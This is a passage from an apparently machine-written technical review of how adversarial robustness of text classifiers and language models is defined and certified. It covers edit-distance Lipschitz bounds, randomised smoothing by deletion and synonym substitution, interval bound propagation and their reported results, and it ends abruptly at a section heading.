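Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) had already defined distance in terms of the oracle in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*. They describe the classifier and the oracle as each first extracting features, with its own metric on them, and then choosing a label. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that is close to $x$ under the oracle's metric and has the same true label, but that the classifier labels differently. The classifier is "strong-robust" if the probability of such a difference is below a chosen limit.

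Their main theorem assumes that the classifier gives the same label to any two inputs within $\delta_1$ of each other in its own features. It is then strong-robust exactly when any two inputs that lie within $\delta_2$ of each other in the oracle's features also lie within $\delta_1$ of each other in the classifier's. In other words, inputs that are nearly the same to the oracle must be nearly the same to the classifier. (Wang and colleagues call this a "finer topology" for the classifier. In standard usage it is the coarser one, since the classifier makes no distinctions that the oracle doesn't.)

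One unnecessary feature can therefore make a classifier non-robust, however accurate it is. For example, if a sentiment classifier also relies on the length of a review, an attacker can add neutral sentences until the label changes. A classifier that lacks a necessary feature may still be strong-robust, but it won't be accurate. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which Wang and colleagues describe as strong-robust and useless.

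A comparison of this kind can pass the rescaling test, because it depends on which inputs are close and not on the units. The definition "the model is robust if a synonym moves its representation by less than 0.1" fails the test. If we multiply a layer's outputs by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the model gives exactly the same answers, but that layer's representations move ten times as far, so the model may no longer count as robust. Similarly, a radius of 0.001 in La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's experiments means little unless the reader knows that the embedding space was about 3.17 across.

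A definition that ignores units may guarantee very little. Wang and colleagues prove that a classifier with the same features as the oracle is strong-robust whichever norms measure the distances, and summarise this as "norm doesn't matter". But the result doesn't establish how large $\delta_2$ can be. With a finite set of texts, one can choose $\delta_2$ smaller than every non-zero distance between them, so that the condition applies only to texts that the oracle's features don't distinguish. A useful guarantee needs a specific $\delta_2$, and nobody knows what its units would be for human judgement.

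*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) replaces the oracle's metric with two finite lists for each text, one of edits that preserve meaning and one of edits that change it. It scales all embeddings to length 1, which removes the rescaling problem. Its "selective gap" is the smallest squared distance that any meaning-changing edit moves the embedding, minus the largest squared distance that any meaning-preserving edit moves it. If these are 0.09 and 0.04, the gap is 0.05. A positive gap means that every listed meaning-changing edit moves the embedding farther than any listed meaning-preserving edit does. The check is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only the listed edits.

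### Averages and Lipschitz continuity

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a classifier's robustness as the expected probability that its label stays the same after a small change to the input. A score of 0.99 could mean that each input is vulnerable to 1% of changes, or that 1% of inputs fail under every change and the rest fail under none. A user with one important input needs to know which case applies.

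A definition is confusing when it mixes the two kinds of claim. The formula for strong-robustness follows "for all $x, x'$" with a probability, so it's unclear what is random. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) is more explicit. One of its theorems is about the largest change in the model's output, but its practical measure is the average change, which may be much smaller.

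Averaging also makes the comparison with Lipschitz continuity difficult. For example, suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If we pick an input at random and shift it by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction, the output changes 0.5% of the time. This function would be robust under a definition that allows the output to change 1% of the time. But two points on either side of 0.5 can be arbitrarily close while their outputs differ by 1, so the function has no Lipschitz constant.

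By contrast, *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition that fits the Lipschitz one. It requires the outputs for a stated set of altered inputs to stay within a stated set of acceptable outputs. The definition doesn't use a metric, but for images the set of altered inputs can be all those whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most $\varepsilon$. If the scores are Lipschitz with respect to the largest coordinate difference, the classifier satisfies the definition for every $\varepsilon$ below its certified radius.

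### What users take a certificate to mean

Even a good definition can mislead people about a model's safety. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers present certificates as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the certificates bound the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The two distances are the same only if the original label was right and nobody had already tampered with the input.

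Suppose an attacker changes five characters in a fraudulent message, and a spam filter now labels it harmless with a certificate for up to three edits. The certificate guarantees only that the label would stay the same after up to three further edits, though a user might take "certified" to mean that the message is safe. To rule out a successful attack, the user would also need to know that the attacker had made no more than three edits.

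Cullen and colleagues add that a classifier with the same output everywhere would certify every input. They also point out that a radius means little on its own because a radius of 2 could contain all the other examples in a dataset or none of them. Certificates may also help attackers by showing them where not to search. They conclude that certified robustness may currently offer more "security theater" than security.

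The paper acknowledges the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none, and answers that false confidence can lead people to neglect other protections. This is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements of what users believe. Whatever they believe, the gap in meaning exists, and much of it would close if each certificate stated its task, the set of texts it covers, and a warning that the label may be wrong.

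### Where the tests conflict

The hardest requirements to reconcile are letting the answer change when it should and keeping the check practical. The error-region definition meets the first, but checking it requires the true label of every altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls this definition "typically not measurable" for that reason and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead.

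Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with a task is as hard as solving the task. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, one could correctly label any new input by giving it the label of the nearest example, so the classifier would no longer be needed.

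Chowdhury and Urner run into the same problem with the radius in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They construct cases in which a radius that is slightly too large makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. They therefore let the radius vary between inputs, and require the label to stay the same around an input only as far as the best possible classifier's label does. Since nobody has that classifier, they estimate the radius as a fraction of the distance to the nearest training example with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, the balls around differently labelled examples can't overlap. Applying this to text still requires choosing a distance.

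Some tasks have a usable oracle. Wang and colleagues mention malicious PDF files, where one can open the file in a virtual machine and observe what it does. This is too slow for routine filtering but fast enough for checking a sample of altered files. For most language tasks, the oracle is a person. A compromise that takes less work is to judge types of edit instead of individual texts. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) provides 68 types of edit intended to preserve meaning and measures how well each one does so.

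Covering the worst case also conflicts with keeping the computation manageable. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted synonyms, there are $6^{20}$ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, including the original. Testing a thousand of them at random is easy but supports only a claim about averages. Bounding the model's output over a whole region of embedding space can cover every version, but the region also contains vectors that no text produces, so a proof of robustness may fail because of inputs that nobody could send.

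Requiring a definition to agree with Lipschitz continuity can also conflict with requiring it to let the answer change. The two requirements are compatible only if the correct answer stays the same throughout the certified radius. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) recommends edit distance as a foundation for Lipschitz continuity on text because it satisfies the axioms of a metric. But the axioms don't ensure that texts a few edits apart have the same correct answer.

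## Can edit distance supply the missing metric?

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Hamming distance, which is defined only for strings of equal length, is the number of positions at which they differ. Counted in words, the Hamming distance between "honestly I liked this film" and "I liked this film honestly" is 5, because moving one word shifts all the others and no position matches. The edit distance is 2, because deleting "honestly" at the start and inserting it at the end turns the first sentence into the second.

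Edit distance satisfies all four axioms of a metric. Only identical strings are at distance 0, the reverse of an edit is also an edit, and going from $x$ to $z$ through $y$ can't take fewer edits than the shortest route. But the distance depends on whether edits are counted in words or characters. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes one word edit or five character edits.

### The worst single edit

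Under edit distance, the best Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest change in output that a single edit can cause in any text:

$$D = \sup_{d(x,x')=1} d_Y(f(x), f(x')).$$

No smaller number can work, because the Lipschitz inequality must hold for texts that are one edit apart. To see that $D$ is large enough, suppose that $x'$ is $k$ edits away from $x$. Making the edits one at a time gives a chain of texts $x = x_0, x_1, \dots, x_k = x'$, and each step moves the output by at most $D$. By the triangle inequality,

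$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} d_Y(f(x_{i-1}), f(x_i)) \le kD = D\,d(x,x').$$

The same proof works for Hamming distance between strings of the same length. The texts in the middle of the chain may be gibberish, so $D$ has to cover edits to gibberish too.

This makes a global constant a very strict requirement. For a classifier with scores between 0 and 1, the certified radius $m/(2L)$ can exceed 2 only if $L$ is below 1/4. Certifying even one text against two edits in this way requires that no single edit to any text change a score by 0.25 or more.

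### String-processing machines

Computer scientists applied Lipschitz continuity to strings before anyone tried it on language models. In *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014) studied machines with a finite number of internal states that read a string one symbol at a time and write another string. They call such a machine $K$-robust if the distance between any two outputs is at most $K$ times the distance between their inputs, whenever the input distance is finite.

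In their example, which uses Hamming distance, one machine turns "aaaa" into "aaaa" but "baaa" into "bbbb". It treats longer strings the same way, so changing the first letter can change any number of output letters, which means the machine is not robust for any $K$. Another machine turns "aaaa" into "bbbb" and "baaa" into "abbb". Changing one input letter changes at most one output letter, so this machine is robust with $K = 1$.

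Henzinger and colleagues proved that checking $K$-robustness is undecidable even for deterministic transducers, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every transducer. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the output never runs more than a fixed number of symbols ahead of or behind the input, and if simple automata can compute the two distances. Transducers that write exactly one letter for each letter they read meet the first condition. But if a transducer can produce more than one output for the same input, the problem can be undecidable even when it writes exactly one letter for each letter it reads.

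These machines are far simpler than language models, so the difficulty does not come from neural networks. If a language model has a maximum input length, a program could in principle check every input. In practice there are too many inputs to check, so certification methods instead compute an upper bound on the effect of an edit.

### A constant for convolutional networks

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derived such a bound for convolutional classifiers that read text one character at a time. Their method, LipsLev, finds a constant for each layer and multiplies the constants together.

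This requires a distance that still works after the first layer, where the text has become a sequence of vectors, so they use the ERP distance ("edit distance with real penalty"). Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to a total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. The ERP distance is the smallest total that turns one sequence into the other. An extra character at the start of a text therefore doesn't count as a change at every later position. If each character's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and length is measured by the largest coordinate in absolute value, every edit adds exactly 1 and the ERP distance is the ordinary edit distance.

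The bound then goes through the network as follows.

- **Embedding.** One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one embedding. Its cost is at most $M(E)$, the largest length of any embedding or distance between any two, whichever is greater.
- **Convolution.** Each output vector combines $q$ neighbouring input vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix $K_1, \dots, K_q$. Every input vector therefore affects $q$ outputs, once through each matrix. If it moves a distance $s$, the outputs move by at most $s(\|K_1\| + \dots + \|K_q\|)$ in total. The activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can't increase this.
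- **Sum.** The network adds up the vectors at all positions. The sum moves no further than the ERP distance between the two sequences.
- **Scores.** The gap between the scores of classes $y$ and $j$ is the product of that sum with a difference of weight vectors, $w_y - w_j$. The gap moves at most $\|w_y - w_j\|$ times as far as the sum, provided that this norm is the one that pairs with the norm used in the earlier layers.

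Writing $M(K^{(i)})$ for the sum of matrix norms in the $i$-th convolutional layer, one edit can change the gap by at most

$$G = \|w_y - w_j\| \cdot \prod_i M(K^{(i)}) \cdot M(E).$$

The label does not change if the number of edits is smaller than the gap divided by $G$ for every rival class $j$. For example, with a gap of 2.5 and $G = 1$, the label stays the same after two edits. The usual margin certificate has a factor of 2, which is absent here because $G$ bounds the change in the gap rather than the change in each score.

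Ordinary training makes $G$ too large for certification. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, normally trained networks labelled 86% to 89% of sentences correctly, but $G$ ranged from 129 to 2,850, so no sentences could be certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. Accuracy dropped to 63% to 67%, but 7% to 11% of sentences could be certified against one edit.

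They tested the method on four datasets. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. "Exact" is the share of texts that kept the correct label when a program tried every possible one-character edit.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified, 1 edit | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Accuracy under attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
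| SST-2 (review sentences) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.2% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| IMDB (whole reviews) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
| Fake-News (articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

On Fake-News the bound is nearly tight, although that result covers only 50 articles. On IMDB it certifies less than half of the reviews that are robust to one edit. In a larger run on 1,000 fake-news articles, the method certified about 4% against ten edits.

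LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It took 0.014 seconds per article on Fake-News, compared with about 979 seconds for trying every edit. A text in these experiments could have up to 85,686 neighbours one edit away, and trying every pair of edits was infeasible.

These networks had only one convolutional layer, and accuracy and certified accuracy fell when Abad Rocamora and colleagues added more layers. The method doesn't extend to transformers, because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Tokenisers, the programs that group characters into tokens, are another obstacle. One misspelt letter can change how a tokeniser splits a word, so a single character edit may amount to several token edits.

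### Voting on texts with missing words

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over a network's labels for randomly altered copies of the input. It needs no Lipschitz constant for the network and also works with transformers. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes each copy by deleting each token of the input independently with probability $p$. A label's true vote share is the probability that the network assigns it to a copy made this way.

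Deleting tokens also protects against insertions and replacements. Suppose $r$ edits turn text $x$ into text $x'$. The tokens that the edits leave alone appear in the same order in both texts, so we can pair them. We then delete tokens from both texts together, flipping one biased coin for each pair, one for each inserted or deleted token, and one for the two tokens in each replacement. Within each text, each token is still deleted independently with probability $p$, so the vote shares are the same as before.

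With probability $p^r$, all the edited tokens disappear. What remains of the two texts is then identical, so the network must give both the same label. The labels can differ only in the other cases, which have a total probability of $1 - p^r$. Hence, for any label,

$$|\text{share}(x) - \text{share}(x')| \le 1 - p^r.$$

Huang and colleagues derive the same bound with a longer argument, which uses the longest string that can be made from both texts by deletion alone.

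With $p = 0.9$ and two classes, a label with a true vote share of 0.85 still wins if its share drops by less than 0.35, because any share above 0.5 is enough to win.

- Four edits can cost at most $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.3439$, which leaves at least 0.506.
- Five edits can cost up to $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.4095$, which could leave only 0.4405.

The vote is therefore certified against four edits but not five.

The true share is unknown in practice, because the number of possible copies doubles with every token. A program has to estimate it from a sample and use a lower bound that the true share exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. If 85% of 4,000 sampled copies received the label, that bound would be about 0.84. Four edits could then bring the share just below 0.5, so the certificate would shrink to three edits.

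The radius also has an upper limit, because even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold only while $p^r$ is above 1/2. At $p = 0.9$, the limit is six edits. Raising $p$ to 0.995 increases it to 138, but leaves the classifier with about one token in every 200.

That can be enough if the input is long and the evidence is spread throughout it. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the input is a program file and the tokens are its bytes. On one dataset with $p = 0.995$, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, just below the ceiling, and 91% of files were labelled correctly and certified at 128 bytes. At $p = 0.999$, the median radius rose to 688 bytes but accuracy fell to 83.7%. Smoothing reduced accuracy more on a second dataset, from 98.9% to 86.9% at $p = 0.99$.

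A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the first dataset, but it may still matter to an attacker. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of malware-detection rules on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each. An attacker could therefore evade most of these rules with fewer edits than the certificate covers. Huang and colleagues also lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing overall accuracy.

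In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to text and to more than two classes. The leading label can lose at most $1 - p^r$ of the vote and the runner-up can gain at most as much, so the prediction is safe if the gap between them exceeds $2(1 - p^r)$. They fine-tuned the transformer RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words and counted edits in words.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Words deleted | Median certified radius |
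|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 80% | 2 |
| Film review sentiment (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 90% | 2 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 90% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 90% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95% | 8 |

In experiments, smoothing also helped against attacks that make more edits than the certificates cover, though this protection isn't guaranteed. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, reduced ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews to 8% and the smoothed version's to 54%.

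Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with RS-Del on their own small networks. On AG-News, LipsLev certified 38.8% of texts against one edit and RS-Del only 4.6%, though RS-Del did better on SST-2. The comparison probably understates what RS-Del's deletion method can do, because it seems to have used networks that weren't trained on shortened texts. Huang and colleagues warn that smoothing generally works poorly on such networks.

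A single deletion rate is awkward when input lengths vary. At $p = 0.9$, a 231-word review keeps about 23 words, but a 38-word news item keeps only about four. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the rate depend on properties of the input, such as its length. The simple argument above no longer works, because inserting a word can change the deletion rate for every other word. *AdaptDel* instead bounds the change in vote share by solving a knapsack problem, a standard optimisation problem, and reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness over a wider range of inputs.

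### A curve instead of a constant

The bound $1 - p^r$ grows more slowly with each extra edit, so a single Lipschitz constant describes it badly. The modulus of continuity keeps the whole curve. For each distance $t$, it is the largest difference in output between any two inputs at most $t$ apart:

$$\omega(t) = \sup_{d_X(x,x') \le t} d_Y(f(x), f(x')).$$

The smallest valid Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $\omega(t)/t$, which is the slope of the lowest straight line from the origin that stays on or above the curve $\omega$. Under edit distance, this constant is $\omega(1)$, the largest change a single edit can cause. The margin certificate also holds for edit distance. If $\omega$ bounds the change in each score, an input at distance $t$ keeps the same label whenever the margin exceeds $2\omega(t)$.

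For deletion smoothing with $p = 0.9$, one edit changes a vote share by at most 0.1, so the vote share is Lipschitz with $L = 0.1$. After four edits, this linear bound allows a loss of 0.4, while the curve allows 0.3439. In the worked example, the label stays the same if its vote share falls by less than 0.35, so the linear bound certifies three edits and the curve certifies four.

*Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) gives two examples from ordinary calculus. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no Lipschitz constant, because it is infinitely steep at 0, but its modulus of continuity is $\sqrt{t}$. The function $\tanh$ has Lipschitz constant 1, which would allow its output to change by 200 between −100 and 100, but the output never changes by more than 2.

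Their discrete modulus of continuity estimates the curve from a finite sample of inputs. For each $t$, it finds the largest output difference between two sampled inputs at most $t$ apart. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. The estimate can never be too high, but it is often too low because the sample may miss the worst pair. On MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits, comparing images only within batches of ten gave a Lipschitz estimate of 0.179 for one network, while comparing all the images gave 0.242.

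A certificate needs an upper bound, which the sampled curve can't provide. Dölz and colleagues prove that the curve's error is at most $3\omega(r)$ if every possible input lies within $r/2$ of a sampled one. But using this as a guarantee would require already having a bound on $\omega(r)$ and a sample that covers the whole input space.

The curve is more useful for diagnosis. For labelled data, it stays at zero up to the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and then jumps. Dölz and colleagues compared this curve with the network's curve and found a close match for well-trained networks and a poor match for networks that had failed to learn the training data. The experiments covered house prices, flower measurements and images, but not text or transformers.

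### Small changes to long prompts

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between two prompts of equal length as the fraction of positions where their tokens differ, which is the Hamming distance divided by the length. They prove that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of positions, a transformer's next-token distributions for them differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

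This would be trivial for prompts of one fixed length, since a $\delta$ smaller than one token's share of the prompt would allow no changes. The theorem is informative because $\delta$ depends on the model and $\varepsilon$ but not on the length. If $\delta$ were 0.01, changing up to ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt could not move the output by more than $\varepsilon$. But Pasten and colleagues don't calculate $\delta$ for any real model, so the theorem can't certify a particular prompt.

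The result holds for transformers that generate text from left to right, with a fixed number of layers. It assumes that the vectors encoding token positions are bounded, as they are in the common sinusoidal and rotary methods. It also assumes that every operation is continuous. Normalisation layers are continuous if they add a small positive number to the denominator, as they usually do.

The main reason is that attention takes averages. When all vectors stay within a bounded region, no token's attention weight can be more than a fixed multiple of another's, so a small fraction of tokens gets only a small fraction of the total weight. Early positions complicate the proof because they attend to only a few tokens, so changing one of those tokens can matter a lot. Pasten and colleagues show that such disturbances affect only a small share of positions at each layer.

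This stability can prevent a model from giving correct answers. Suppose one endless string is all zeros and another has ones at ever longer intervals. The fraction of positions where they differ shrinks towards zero. A model of this kind that confidently continues the first string will eventually also predict zero where the second has a one, so it can't learn both.

Pasten and colleagues also tested the effect on code. They took 100 Python functions and changed one token in each to create a syntax error, then asked several models whether each version would compile. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters responded to the change in 21% of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 in none. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family did better than smaller ones. These results are consistent with the theorem but don't show that it explains them, since a model that is bad at finding syntax errors would also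 give the same answer for both versions.

The theorem does not cover models that write out intermediate reasoning whose length grows with the prompt. It also excludes attention that becomes sharper as the text gets longer, which made models noticeably more sensitive in the experiments. The limit therefore applies to only one way that language models produce answers.

### One edit can reverse the meaning

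The main objection to edit distance is that a single edit can change the correct answer. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" is a one-word edit that reverses the sentiment. A correct classifier gives the two sentences different labels, so both must have a certified radius of zero, however good the certification method is.

Counting characters doesn't solve the problem. "I can now recommend this film" becomes "I can not recommend this film" when one letter changes.

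Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in the *RS-Del* paper. "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat", so a classifier with a certificate of radius 1 around "He likes cat" must misclassify one of the other two. Deletion smoothing makes such errors hard to avoid. With $p = 0.9$, an inserted "not" is missing from 90% of the shortened copies, so it can change the vote share by at most 0.1 and can change the predicted label only if the vote was already close.

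The results for CERT-ED fit this explanation. It used the same deletion rate for spam messages and film reviews, which had almost the same average length. The median radius was six words for spam, the highest possible at that rate, but two for reviews. Smoothing also lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on reviews but by only 0.2 on spam. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment often depends on single words such as "not", while detecting fake news relies more on features of the whole text.

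Edit distance is most useful when small edits rarely change the correct answer and when the number of edits reflects what an attacker can do, as in malware detection. Longer texts are also easier to certify. In the LipsLev experiments, the AG-News texts that could be certified against one edit averaged 259 characters, while those that could not averaged 228.

The opposite error occurs with paraphrases. "I would happily watch it again" expresses much the same opinion as "the film was good", but the two share no words and are six edits apart. Any text of up to six words is within six edits of "the film was good", so a certificate large enough to cover the paraphrase would also cover "I would never watch it again".

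## Can a set of permitted changes replace distance?

Under edit distance, "the film was not good" is closer to "the film was good" than "I would happily watch it again" is. One way around this is to stop measuring changes and list them instead. For every text $x$, someone specifies a set $N(x)$ of permitted changes, which are the rewrites under which the model has to keep its behaviour. A classifier $f$ is then robust at $x$ if

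$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in N(x).$$

This definition doesn't assign a number to each rewrite. For a sentiment classifier, $N$("the film was good") can include "I would happily watch it again" and leave out "the film was not good". For a classifier of sentence structure, the set can include "the film was bad". The hard part becomes specifying a suitable set and checking the model on every rewrite in it.

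### Sets written as small programs

In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) describe the set of permitted changes with a short list of rules. Each rule has a pattern that finds parts of the text, a function that lists their replacements, and a limit on how many times the rule may apply.

For example, one rule deletes stop words, very common words such as "are" and "at". If the rule can be applied up to twice, it can turn "They are at school" into "They at school", "They are school" or "They school". Rules can also be combined. Suppose one rule can replace "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another can swap two neighbouring vowels, each at most once. "This house is nice" then has six versions including the original, one of which is "This huose is pleasant". Two rules can't change the same part of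 a text, so the vowels in "pleasant" stay in order.

If the set is small, a program can try every member. Zhang and colleagues did this for a word-level network on the film-review sentences of SST-2. They permitted up to two stop-word deletions, two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. A normally trained network labelled 82.4% of the original sentences correctly, but it labelled every permitted version correctly for only 42.4%. Their training method searches for harmful versions under some rules and computes bounds for others. It raised the share of sentences with every version labelled correctly to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy on the original sentences to 77.7%.

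Trying every version soon becomes impossible. A 56-word sentence has at most 68,002 versions with up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions. A 300-character string has more than 20 billion versions if up to four characters can be deleted and one can be replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard.

### Bounding every combination at once

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word of a text at once, each with any word from its own list of substitutes. A typical film review in their data has about $10^{31}$ permitted versions. To cover them all, they used interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every number in the network, layer by layer.

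Take the text "great film", where "superb" may replace "great" and "movie" may replace "film". Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers.

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 1 |
| superb | 4 | 2 |
| film | 1 | 0 |
| movie | 1 | 1 |

A small network adds the first numbers to get $A$ and the second numbers to get $B$. It computes $h_1 = \max(0, A - B)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, B - 2)$, and its score is $h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$. The label is "positive" if the score is above 0. The limits pass through the network as follows.

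- **Totals.** $A$ lies between $3 + 1 = 4$ and $4 + 1 = 5$, and $B$ lies between $1 + 0 = 1$ and $2 + 1 = 3$.
- **Hidden layer.** $A - B$ lies between $4 - 3 = 1$ and $5 - 1 = 4$, so $h_1$ does too. $B - 2$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.
- **Score.** The score lies between $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and $4 - 0 = 4$.

Even the lower limit is positive, so all four versions get the label "positive", and one pass through the network has proved it.

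The four actual scores are 3, 2, 3 and 1.5, so the lower limit of 0.5 is lower than necessary. A score of 0.5 would require $A = 4$, which comes from "great", and $B = 3$, which comes from "superb", but no version has both values. If the label were "positive" only for scores above 1, all four versions would still get it, but the method couldn't certify them.

This slack grows with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) omits results for interval bounds on BERT, explaining that the interval grows exponentially with depth and becomes too loose to use.

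Jia and colleagues worked with small networks and trained them to keep the limits tight. They also passed the word vectors through a trained layer before computing the first intervals, so that each interval would fit a word and its substitutes more closely. Without this step, they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews.

A convolutional network trained to withstand the permitted word substitutions was guaranteed to label 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews correctly under every permitted combination. A search for harmful substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the guaranteed lower bound was nearly tight. A normally trained network scored only 7.9% under the same attack. One of its errors came from changing "found" to "discovered" in a review that began "I've finally found a movie worse than". The robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

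*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to substituted characters as well as synonyms.

### Voting over synonyms

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth because it uses only the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes these copies by replacing each word with a randomly chosen related word.

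The method uses two sets for each word. The attacker may choose any word from the synonym set, while the method draws a random replacement from a larger set, usually of up to 100 words. If the attacker changes "good" to "fine", the random draws come from the larger set for "fine". Suppose the larger sets for "good" and "fine" have 100 words each and share 95. We can then pair the random draws for the two texts so that they give the same word 95% of the time.

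Let $q_i$ be the smallest such overlap between the $i$-th word and any of its synonyms. With probability at least $\prod_i q_i$, every draw agrees. By the same argument as for deletion smoothing, the share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most

$$1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

For ten replaceable words with an overlap of 0.95 each, the bound is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. With two classes, the vote is safe if the winning share exceeds 0.90. For twenty such words the bound is 0.64, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. Long texts need overlaps very close to 1. Words without synonyms have an overlap of exactly 1 and do not raise the bound.

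The method certified 87.35% of IMDB film reviews with BERT, even when the attacker could replace every word. An ordinary BERT model had 91% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under a synonym attack. With a convolutional network, the smoothed classifier certified 81.16%, compared with the 79.74% that Ye and colleagues obtained using the interval method of Jia and colleagues. On Amazon reviews, the smoothed classifier certified 24.92% and the interval method 14.00%.

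A certified accuracy of this kind depends on the synonym sets as well as the model, so it can rank methods only within one experiment. The interval method reached 79.74% in Ye and colleagues' experiment and 74.2% in the original one, which used different synonym sets. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% as the best result on IMDB among the methods it compares, well below SAFER's 87.35%.

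### Certificates for larger language models

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a four-step procedure to apply smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without access to its internals.

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps only the top ones.
2. The program hides a random selection of the remaining words and fills each gap with a similar word, producing 1,000 versions.
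3. It groups the versions by the similarity of their embeddings and discards all but the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each remaining version, and the most common answer wins.

The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words. RanMASK leaves the hidden words blank, and SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill them in.

| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
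| SST-2 (review sentences) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News (news topics) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

These radii are not fully guaranteed, because they depend on an approximation. The proof bounds the change in vote share by $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the probability that at least one changed word stays visible and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on how often the answer differs when one does. The value of $\gamma$ is unknown, and only 1 is always safe. Wang, Jin and colleagues approximate $\gamma$ with the vote share, assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether a changed word is visible.

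The approximation can decide the outcome. Suppose an attacker changes two words in a 20-word text and each version leaves four words visible. Then

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{18}{4} \Big/ \binom{20}{4} \approx 0.37.$$

With two classes and a vote share of 0.8, setting $\gamma = 1$ guarantees a share of only 0.43, which is too low for a certificate. Setting $\gamma = 0.8$ guarantees 0.505, which is just enough.

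The proof also requires that gaps be filled using only the words still visible. Looking up synonyms of the hidden word breaks this condition, because a changed word may have different synonyms. And the proof bounds the vote over all versions, while the reported vote counts only the largest group. The radii are therefore better read as estimates than as strict certificates.

They also don't describe a set of permitted changes. The random versions use similar words, but the radius counts replaced words of any kind. So, as with edit distance, a single replacement can change the correct answer, for example when "three" becomes "four" in a maths problem.

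### How permitted changes spread along chains

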